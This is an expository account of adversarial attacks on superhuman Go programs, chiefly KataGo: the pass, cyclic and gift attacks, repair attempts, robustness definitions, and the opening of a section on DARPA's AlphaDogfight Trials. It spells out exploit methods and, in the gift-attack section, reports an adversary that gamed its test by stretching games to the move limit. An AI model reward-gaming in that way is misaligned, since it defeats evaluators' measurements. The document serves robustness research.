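Another option is to search for difficult positions instead of training an opponent to reach them. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, did this for TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The method groups game situations by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball is in. It repeatedly alters the situations and keeps those in which TiZero does worst compared with another program in the same position. This can reveal weaknesses in positions that an adversary starting from kick-off would rarely reach, although a real opponent might not be able to reach them either.

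#### Number of runs

Training involves chance, so one run may miss a weakness that another would find. If each run has a 20% chance of finding an exploit, five independent runs will all miss it about 33% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to reduce that below 5%. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim and used the best one. This is reasonable for a lower bound on the victim's vulnerability, since an attacker needs only one method that works, but the chosen adversary's win rate should be measured in new games so that a lucky result doesn't inflate it.

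Repeated runs help less if they all have the same flaw. Timbers and colleagues ran their chess attack three times and got similar results each time, as one would expect if the adversary never had any wins to learn from. Using different learning methods gives some protection against this. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of games with very large numbers of players, trains attackers with three methods and reports the highest result. The other two methods reached at least 94% of that result, which makes it less likely that a fault in one method was hiding a much larger weakness, although all three could still miss the same exploit.

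## How superhuman Go programs were beaten

KataGo was clearly good at its game, unlike the simulated robots that lost to an opponent lying on the floor. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it in 2022, and they chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

The project grew out of a position that Michael Dennis, a member of the team, devised to confuse KataGo. In a hand-built position that the team published, Black can always win by following a simple rule about which groups of stones to connect, yet when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. But the position looked nothing like one from a real game, and an opponent had no obvious way to reach it. The team wanted a weakness that an opponent could exploit by playing legal moves from an empty board.

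### Training the adversary

The adversary trained against a fixed KataGo network and, like any player, could only place stones or pass. Its only special access was that it could query KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but not the weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo can query it the same way.

The adversary chose its moves with a tree search much like KataGo's, but it modeled the opponent's replies differently. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find strong replies, which makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is a copy, but not for an attacker looking for blunders. The adversary's search instead samples KataGo's replies from the move probabilities given by KataGo's policy head. Suppose a trap works unless KataGo plays one particular move, and the policy head gives that move a probability of 5%. An ordinary search would concentrate on the saving move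 and reject the trap. The adversary's search would sample that move only one time in 20, so it would rate the trap highly.

This method takes little compute but treats KataGo as if it played without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that could take almost 2.5 million evaluations for a single move, so the team mostly used the simpler method. They also trained the adversary only on its own turns, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

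The adversary's network started with random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, with six blocks of layers instead of 40. A random start had probably left the chess adversary with no wins to learn from. To address this, the team kept KataGo's extra training targets, such as predicting who will own each point at the end, so the adversary could learn something even from a loss. They also trained it against gradually stronger opponents.

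The curriculum for the main attack had 28 stages. The adversary first played a very early KataGo network with no search, and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. Once the adversary reached the newest network, the team increased KataGo's search in steps, from 2 visits up to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate for each step.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one Nvidia V100 processor, about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but the later games took a lot of computing because KataGo was searching so much. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The team tracked the computing used because anyone could beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer, which would not show that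 KataGo had a particular weakness.

### The pass attack

Stones in Go don't move once a player has placed them. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures the group by filling the last one. A group is alive if it encloses two separate empty spaces, or eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. If it can neither make two eyes nor escape, players call it dead, even while it is on the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row.

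People then agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count the score, but programs need rules that work without an agreement. The team used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, the most common ruleset in KataGo's training. Each side scores a point for each of its stones and for each empty point in an area that touches only its own colour. An empty area that touches both colours counts for nobody. The rules remove dead stones only from territory so secure that its owner could pass for the rest of the game without losing it.

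The first adversary took one corner and let KataGo have the rest of the board. It scattered a few stones in KataGo's area that any human player would consider dead, then passed. If KataGo passed too, the game ended and the adversary won with its corner, because the scattered stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting.

This attack worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games against the newest KataGo network playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move before passing, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% and its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points. It then passed and lost by about 86 points.

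#### Was it only a scoring trick?

In the Reddit discussion that xutw21 started in November 2022, many Go players pointed out that KataGo would have won under the rules people use, and that it had correctly considered the scattered stones dead. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, suspected that KataGo had never trained under the rule that made it lose.

Adam Gleave replied for the research team that KataGo's network receives the rules as an input and had trained under these rules. He added that the team had turned off the options that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents. Pelrine then accepted that the result was more than a quirk of the rules, and he later joined the team as its Go expert.

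Search is a bigger problem for the pass attack. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais* argued that people rarely run KataGo with so little search, and that a modest amount is enough to show what happens if both sides pass. The team's later tests support this. When KataGo used eight visits, the adversary's win rate fell to about 15%, or 88% if the adversary used a more accurate but more compute-intensive model of KataGo. At 32 or more visits, the adversary could not beat KataGo.

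The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported a win rate above 50% against a "near-superhuman" KataGo. The later tests, which used settings closer to those of real matches, did not support this claim. The pass attack exposed a real mistake in KataGo's network, but the mistake hardly affected the program in normal use.

#### Removing the trick

The team responded by patching KataGo so that it could pass only when every remaining legal move was inside its own completely secure territory. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it with 2,048 visits each. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program.

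The patch also created a new weakness. In a standoff called a seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so passing may be the right choice, but the patched program could not pass. One adversary learned to set up these standoffs, though it lost to the original KataGo. The team therefore had reason to check that any later attack also worked without the patch.

They then repeated the whole procedure against the patched program. The new adversary found the cyclic attack, which worked with or without the patch, even when the program used far more search.

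### A cyclic attack from start to finish

Pelrine analysed one game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White. The adversary opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. A person playing Black from that position in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20, the adversary began building a small square of four stones in KataGo's area. By normal standards these stones were dead, so they posed no apparent threat. Elsewhere the adversary played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

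At move 74, the adversary started to surround the KataGo stones that enclosed the adversary's small group. This took more than 100 moves, during which KataGo's stones formed a ring around the small group. In a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances is above 99% during this stage.

Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for a few months might find. After that the ring could not escape and KataGo had effectively lost, although play went on for another 109 moves. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays high well after the ring can no longer be saved, and collapses only when the capture is close, often just one move away. In some games it swings wildly first. The adversary's estimate changes much more slowly.

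Capturing the ring is worth so many points that the rest of the board hardly matters, but the adversary has very little if the capture fails. The project page *Cyclic attack* shows sample games at ten million visits in which the adversary wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points and loses by 127.5 and 282.5.

### How often it worked, and why search did not stop it

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these tests:

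| KataGo's settings | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original, 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| Original, 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is based on 50 games and has a 95% interval of about 58% to 84%, so the adversary still wins more than half its games. At this setting, KataGo examines nearly 17,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary and takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Giving the adversary more search did not help it, which suggests that its strategy doesn't depend on looking further ahead than KataGo.

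KataGo can search only so far ahead, and it uses the value head to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the value head rates the ring as safe, the search won't detect the danger unless it follows the right sequence almost to the capture. The policy head also directs the search towards other parts of the board.

More search helps KataGo to some extent. Pelrine selected ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had learned to set up captures further ahead. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in games against less search. The team also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five when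 given a billion.

The adversary learned this slowly. After about 220 million training steps, it could beat KataGo without search by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, but it won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps, it was mostly attacking rings. It didn't win consistently against strong search until nearly 500 million steps, when its traps became deeper.

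Being stronger didn't protect KataGo either. As the adversary got better at beating the newest network, it got worse at beating a very early and much weaker one. Pelrine thinks that the early network, though no better at recognizing the danger, made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. The newest network plays more efficiently, which usually wins more points but leaves it more exposed to this attack.

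### Other programs, and attacks by hand

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so its opponents kept playing moves that differed from the predictions.

These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. In the comments on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers calculates that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would be among the top 250 players. The adversary is much weaker than that at Go in general.

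Pelrine, the amateur who learned the attack from the adversary's games, did much better playing it by hand. His main test was against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on the Go server KGS, where it was the strongest program available. He won 14 of 15 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval for his win rate of 68% to 99.8%.

He also won after giving the program three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A professional with a nine-stone head start would be practically certain to beat any person or program. In other games, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits.

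His method has the same main steps as the adversary's. He makes a small group for the program to surround, then surrounds the stones the program used to do so. He has to make the capture certain before the program defends, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. In one game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded KataGo's ring of stones by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

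Pelrine told reporters that the attack was not "super-difficult" to learn and that a human opponent would easily spot it, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*. He also played in the corners to distract the program. But he is far better than the average player. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about 6-dan amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess.

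Other people have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, FineArt and Sai. A Go forum user mentions a successful attempt by a player ranked 5-kyu, an ordinary club level. These results make it very likely that the adversary had found an idea that people could understand and adapt to new positions and opponents, rather than a precise arrangement of stones that only a computer could reproduce. All of Pelrine's wins came against programs without special training on ring positions. KataGo's developers began adding such training in December 2022.

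### A cycle that includes beginners

KataGo beats the best human players, the adversary beats KataGo, and beginners beat the adversary. According to *Human games*, the novice who beat it was Tony Wang, the paper's lead author. He won his two published games by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

The test wasn't entirely fair to the adversary, because its search predicted KataGo's replies rather than Wang's. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have made much difference, since the adversary also does badly against versions of KataGo it hasn't trained on. Its beginner-level ranking on KGS is further evidence for their view.

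The adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it has little chance of winning if the trap fails. A beginner who sees that a group is in danger and saves it is therefore likely to win. KataGo is much better than a beginner at almost everything else in the game, but the result against this adversary depends on recognising that danger.

### Why rings might confuse the network

David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the problem lies in how its network counts liberties. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in layers. In each layer, a point mostly receives information from the points right next to it, so information about a distant part of a group has to travel from stone to stone through many layers.

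In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu compares this to a game of telephone. A stone might receive a count of three liberties from the stones to its east, add one of its own, and pass four to the west. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree, because every count starts at an end. A ring has no ends, so the same liberties can be added again when the count goes round a second time.

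Suppose a ring of 20 stones has only four liberties. Counting them once around the ring gives four, which is correct. Continuing around a second time gives eight, which would make a group that the opponent could soon capture look fairly safe.

A network could learn to avoid this mistake, but only with a more complicated method, which self-play did little to encourage. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games.

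Some good evidence supports his explanation. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement went away. Wang and colleagues found that breaking a ring by changing a single stone caused large changes in a few channels of one layer of the network. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. Wu also found the same misjudgement in Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, which all use convolutional networks.

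None of this shows exactly what the network calculates. In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know what KataGo had learned without working out what its network does. "Definitely it's not proven!" Wu replied, though he has put his confidence in the general explanation at over 70%.

Convolution may be only part of the cause. Gleave's team later built a Go program on a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. It was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack, according to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*. Rings would be just as rare in the games it trained on, so the lack of examples may matter more than the type of network.

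### Are these programs superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* states one view in its title. The post's original title made the stronger claim that Go had been "un-solved", but its author changed it after readers objected that nobody had ever solved Go.

People who defend the word "superhuman" can point out that it normally describes how a program does against human players in ordinary games. KataGo is far ahead by that standard, and the attack doesn't change that. They can also question how much credit Pelrine deserves for the win, since a program discovered the weakness, after about a million games and with a seventh of KataGo's training budget. One commenter imagined someone preparing for the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by running millions of games against a perfect simulation of him, and thought it would be borderline whether that person had really beaten Carlsen.

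The post's author replied that chess players already prepare with computers and still get the credit when they win. Pelrine also had to apply a general idea to a new position each time, not just memorise moves. The skill gap matters too, because although a champion may well have weaknesses that a rival could find with enough preparation, it would be very surprising if an amateur could use one to win 14 of 15 games, let alone with a huge handicap.

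In the Reddit discussion, Wu wrote that KataGo is superhuman only in positions that resemble those from its self-play. He estimated that about once every couple of high-level professional games, KataGo or another program misses a major tactic that the human players judged correctly, even with tens of thousands of visits. Rare opening sequences of the flying knife used to cause similar mistakes, and he had to add examples of them to KataGo's training by hand. KataGo still beats professionals because it gains more over the rest of the game than it loses in such positions.

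The two sides agree about nearly all the facts. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reports that Wu now calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases", and that Gleave says "typically superhuman". Both phrases are better than "superhuman" alone. Someone who uses KataGo to review their games can reasonably call it superhuman and trust most of its advice, but the word would badly mislead someone about to bet on KataGo against an opponent who had studied it.

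### What the earlier matches had tested

By around 2020 or 2021, before anyone trained an adversary against KataGo, Wu had noticed that Go programs misjudged rings. He and the other developers didn't know that an opponent could consistently produce these positions and win with them. The weakness looked like one of many rare mistakes, which had not stopped the programs from beating everyone they played.

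ELF OpenGo is the clearest example of a weakness that a match against humans can fail to reveal. An early version won all 20 of its games against professionals. The final version was about 150 Elo points stronger but still lost five games to an adversary that had never trained against it. AlphaGo, which DeepMind never released, may have had the same weakness when it beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie.

Wu's estimate helps explain why professional matches didn't reveal the problem. If dangerous rings occur in at most 0.1% of ordinary games, the chance of at least one appearing in 20 games is under 2%, and in AlphaGo's 60 online games it is under 6%. To exploit a ring, the human player would also have had to surround it and guess that the program wouldn't defend it.

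Professionals had little reason to try the plan, because against a competent human it wastes stones on a group that is already dead and gives away most of the board for a trap the opponent will easily see. The matches showed that the programs were better than the best players in the positions strong players normally create, but they provided almost no evidence about positions that strong players avoid because the plan behind them would fail against a decent human.

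## Repairing the weakness and attacking again

KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack by training the program on positions in which it misjudged rings of stones, and the original adversary stopped winning. But that adversary had learned to beat an older network, so someone who still wanted to beat KataGo would retrain the adversary against the new one.

Testing a repaired player only against the old adversary can be misleading. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every game to an opponent who always chooses paper. If the player switches to always choosing scissors, the old opponent loses every game and the repair looks perfect. But a new opponent can win every game by always choosing rock, so the player's exploitability is still 1, the highest possible.

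A repair therefore needs to be tested against an adaptive attack, one developed or retrained against the repaired system. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair this way, using the same attack method as Wang and colleagues. They expected robustness to be unusually easy to achieve in Go, because the programs are far better than people on average, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a program can become harder to exploit without playing worse in ordinary games. The cyclic attack was also an obvious first target, since a person can easily teach a novice to defend against it.

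### Three definitions of robustness

Nobody can calculate exploitability for full-size Go, so Tseng and colleagues use three definitions that are easier to test.

A system is human-robust if opponents can't make it commit game-losing mistakes that a person would avoid. To make this precise, the researchers imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the system's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The system is not human-robust if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses when to hand over decisions, so the person doesn't have to guess when the system is about to fail. The improvement must be intentional so that lucky habits don't count. For example, beginners tend to waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which can happen to stop an attack.

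Training-compute robustness is the cost of training a successful adversary. For a system π that still wins a share p of its games, it is

R(π, p) = the least compute that can train an adversary to win at least 1 − p of its games against π.

The adversary can use no more compute per move than π does. Researchers can find only an upper limit on R, because an untried attack may always need less compute. When p is 50%, the compute used to train π is one upper limit, since a copy of π would win half the games. An attacker who has the weights can use a copy without any training, so the measure is informative only about attackers who can query the network but not copy it.

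Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a system's win rate against an adversary rises as the system searches more. The researchers compare this with how quickly its win rate rises against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. If the system needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, extra search is not correcting its mistakes very well.

### Training KataGo on ring positions

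Since December 2022, KataGo has started some of its self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack instead of an empty board. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring. KataGo plays both sides from these positions, so endangered rings come up much more often than in ordinary self-play.

By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search, as *Adversarial policies in Go* reports. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues continued with the strongest network from December 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. The adversaries used 600 visits per move throughout:

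| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | December's cyclic adversary, unchanged | 4,096 | 3% |
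| May 2024 | December's gift adversary, unchanged | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both of the December adversaries to the training. By May, neither was a serious threat. But with more training, the researchers turned the retrained adversary from May 2023 into one that beat the new network in 56% of games. Testing the network against only the two December adversaries would have missed this weakness. The extra training took 293 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 processor. That is about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network, or 9% including all the earlier training that the adversary built on. The adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped, so its win rate may understate the weakness.

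The win rates of 27% and 56% at 65,536 visits come from different adversaries, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to exploit between December and May. The adversary trained against the May network also won 35% of its games against the December network at the same number of visits, so the December network was more vulnerable than it had appeared from the first attack.

The training did help. Before the repair, the original adversary won 72% of its games even when KataGo used ten million visits. Against the repaired networks, none of the later cyclic adversaries won more than 56% at 65,536 visits, a far smaller search. The December adversary also built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that fewer versions of the attack still worked.

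### The gift attack

The researchers trained the gift adversary from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, to encourage it to find something new. The gift adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they estimate that network becomes superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

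The attack depends on the superko rule, which prevents endless games by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. It works like this:

1. KataGo has a stone that the adversary could capture, and plays another next to it for no good reason.
2. The adversary captures both stones by playing a single stone.
3. KataGo would normally capture that single stone in return. But this would leave the board exactly as it was before KataGo added the second stone, so superko forbids it.
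4. The adversary uses the delay to secure a key point, which brings a dead group of its own back to life.

The gift is a strange mistake because KataGo trained with superko rules and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. The gift wouldn't help KataGo even without superko.

In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, the research team's LessWrong post, a KataGo developer wrote that the network had probably learned that the shape in the gift positions was safe and missed the rare case in which it wasn't. Similar shapes occur fairly often in real games and are usually harmless because the stones were played in a different order. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the developer found that changing it didn't change KataGo's predictions in the gift positions.

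The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so the gift attack becomes much less effective when KataGo searches more. After the researchers disclosed it, KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the positions too, which means the repair did not cause the mistake.

At one stage of training, the gift adversary learned to exploit the test itself. It used repeated captures to drag out many games to the 900-move limit, where the program scored the board as it stood. The adversary could therefore win games it would have lost if play had continued. The researchers began scoring these games as losses, which reduced their share from 59% to 22%, and then penalized them more heavily than any normal loss, which eliminated them.

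### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers mostly wanted a stronger Go program, so they devoted only a small amount of its training to attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough repair, beginning with the unrepaired network from June 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

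Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning over 95% of games at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversaries played Go poorly and relied on one kind of trick. The final version also beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds with at least 16 visits.

It did much worse against adversaries it had not trained on. The researchers retrained the last adversary against the final KataGo, and trained two others separately:

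| Adversary | Compute, as a share of the final KataGo's | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last in the series | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Last in the series | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Started before it had learned to attack rings | Under 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Started from the original cyclic adversary | 9% | 512 | 91% |

The adversary in the third row is especially informative because, much like an outside attacker, it had access only to the finished KataGo and not to the versions from earlier rounds. It still learned to attack rings. After about 500 days of computing on one processor, it was winning over 60% of its games at 256 visits, which is faster progress than the original adversary made against the unrepaired KataGo.

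The final KataGo was harder to beat when it searched more. The same adversary won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. The adversary in the last row also failed at high visit counts. The last adversary in the series shows that nine rounds of training plus a normal amount of search were not enough, though finding it took much more compute. Someone who had trained only the other two might have concluded the opposite.

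Some intermediate results were misleading in the same way. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, so a tester who stopped at one of those rounds could have reported a successful repair. But the last adversary beat every version in the series. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck during training.

The final KataGo was also worse at Go than the version the researchers started with, which won 66% of the games between them when each had 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points. For simplicity, the researchers had turned off several features of KataGo's usual training, which may account for some of the difference.

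### Changing the type of network

Wu suspected that KataGo misjudged rings because it used convolution. If so, a program built on a vision transformer might not have the problem. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training one entirely on games against itself.

The new transformer program plays at an estimated top-human level with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the program at 512 visits, although it had never trained against a transformer. After retraining, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, where the distances are much shorter.

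This shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, so replacing convolution alone isn't enough to fix it. Convolution could still make the problem worse, and Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer or another design might solve it. They consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn how to judge rings. The transformer was a much weaker victim than KataGo. It trained for the equivalent of 563 days on one V100, compared with more than 33,000 for KataGo's December 2023 network, so the 78% figure isn't a good guide to how a fully trained transformer would do.

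A hybrid network gave more encouraging results. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, placed transformer layers between convolutional ones in a design called ResTNet. They compared it with a purely convolutional network after training both on a million games between strong human players. Both networks then faced the original cyclic adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, playing each position 30 times:

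| | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the cyclic adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Error in judging who would own the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Win rate against four KataGo networks in normal games | 53.6% | 60.9% |

ResTNet judged rings better and was stronger in ordinary play, so it avoided the loss of strength seen after the nine rounds of training. The result also supports the view that convolution contributes to the problem. But Ju and colleagues report a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is based on treating the 720 games as independent. The games came from only 24 positions, so the true uncertainty is larger.

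Nobody retrained the adversary against ResTNet. KataGo's own repair reduced the original adversary's win rate to 0%, a bigger improvement than ResTNet's, but retrained adversaries could still beat the repaired KataGo. The ResTNet result is good evidence that the design helps with these positions, but very weak evidence about how it would do against an attacker who could adapt.

### Can developers train every exploit away?

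Nate Morse, the Go teacher who discussed the 2026 match with Lantz, argues that exploits have "a short lifespan" because developers can train KataGo on the positions it misunderstands and get a stronger program.

The research supports him on individual exploits. Three months after KataGo's developer added positions from the gift and cyclic adversaries, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack takes very little computing compared with creating it. In the first of their nine rounds, KataGo's win rate against the original adversary levelled off after about 14 days of computing on one processor, compared with the 2,223 days it had taken to train that adversary.

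The defender's advantage is smaller than it looks, because the attacker needs only one version of an attack that still works and can usually find it by modifying an old one. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much compute as the defending side, so the compute needed to find new attacks limited the number KataGo could learn from.

The weakness also comes in many versions. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, the KataGo developer lists some of the ways rings can differ, such as their size, whether they contain an eye, whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties each group has. Ten such features with two options each would give 1,024 kinds of position. Ordinary fights in Go are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for KataGo to learn general lessons. It produces too few rings for that, and what KataGo learns about one kind seems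 to carry over poorly to others. The developer expects any one adversary to find one or two weaknesses, more or less by chance, and miss the rest.

A human player, by contrast, sees only subtle differences between the adversaries' rings and can defend against all the cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against their attacks almost every time, so none of the repaired programs is human-robust. Pelrine, their Go expert, could also carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

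In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a forum thread about the early attacks, Go players had discussed whether the repairs would ever end. One contributor compared the attacks to those on image classifiers, where training on one pattern of misleading noise often leaves a system vulnerable to slightly different noise. The contributor thought the problem might be easier to fix in Go, because each attack so far had involved a clear concept, such as passing or rings. KataGo might learn these concepts one at a time, and once its network had learned one approximately, search could make up for the remaining errors.

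Training hasn't repaired the weakness to rings, though it was reasonable to hope it would. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on them for about 17 months, and the new adversary still won most of its games at 65,536 visits. When KataGo searched more, the strongest adversaries held up better than a copy of KataGo would, so the repaired programs also did badly on inference-compute robustness. They did better against the gift attack and some of the weaker cyclic adversaries.

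Morse accepts that KataGo has many other weaknesses, so he and the researchers mainly disagree about how much those weaknesses matter. That depends partly on whether the developers find out about them. The researchers reported their findings to KataGo's developer, but an attacker who wanted to keep winning would not. Anyone still running the December 2023 network would also remain vulnerable even after the developer trained a better one.

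Tseng and colleagues still think a fully robust Go program may be possible. Developers could train against a much larger collection of attacks if they found more efficient ways to produce them. They could also replace ordinary self-play with methods that explore a wider range of strategies, although league training, which has a similar aim, gave little protection in the Street Fighter tests. Or they could keep updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, as happened with Libratus overnight during its poker match.

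### KataGo's newer networks

Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger type of network that KataGo introduced in May 2024, because doing so would have required changing their software. KataGo has since changed much more. According to KataGo's training site, its developers released the first version to support transformers in July 2026 and described the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. They began moving self-play to transformers in late August. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer, and the developers think fixing some training problems will make these models stronger still.

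Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on any of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks, including the transformers. The earlier experiments don't show whether such an attack would succeed. The vision transformer that lost to the retrained adversary had far less training than KataGo, and the hybrid network that did better never faced an adversary trained to beat it. The 2026 match doesn't show this either, because Shin chose not to try the cyclic attack.

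KataGo's ratings come from about 2.1 million games between KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks to reduce the effect of rock-paper-scissors relationships, which makes the ratings a better measure of ordinary strength. But none of those networks was trained specifically to exploit the newest one, so its high rating is little evidence that the ring weakness is gone.

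## From simulator to aircraft: air combat trials and drone races

A Go program faces the same board and rules in testing and in use, but conditions change for a program that flies an aircraft. The simulator it trained in may be wrong about how the aircraft handles or what its sensors detect. A trial usually pits one aircraft against one other, which leaves out much of real combat. The opponent also follows an agreed plan, whereas an enemy would try anything that might work.

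### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to increase pilots' trust in AI that can fly and fight. Its first step was a competition in simulated dogfights, or close-range fights between aircraft. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes this work. DARPA chose eight teams, ranging from the large defence contractor Lockheed Martin to Heron Systems, a small company.

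The simulator modelled the F-16 fighter using free flight software. The laboratory also wrote practice opponents, from one that only flew straight and level to one that had learned by self-play. Teams flew against these opponents in November 2019 and January 2020, and against each other in May. The final ran for three days in August 2020.

The fights used only guns, and the simulator did not model bullets. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), who built Lockheed's program, give the rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

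(3000 − d) / 2500.

A program did damage four times as fast from 1,000 feet away (0.8 per second) as from 2,500 feet (0.2 per second). An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below the "hard deck", an altitude of 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

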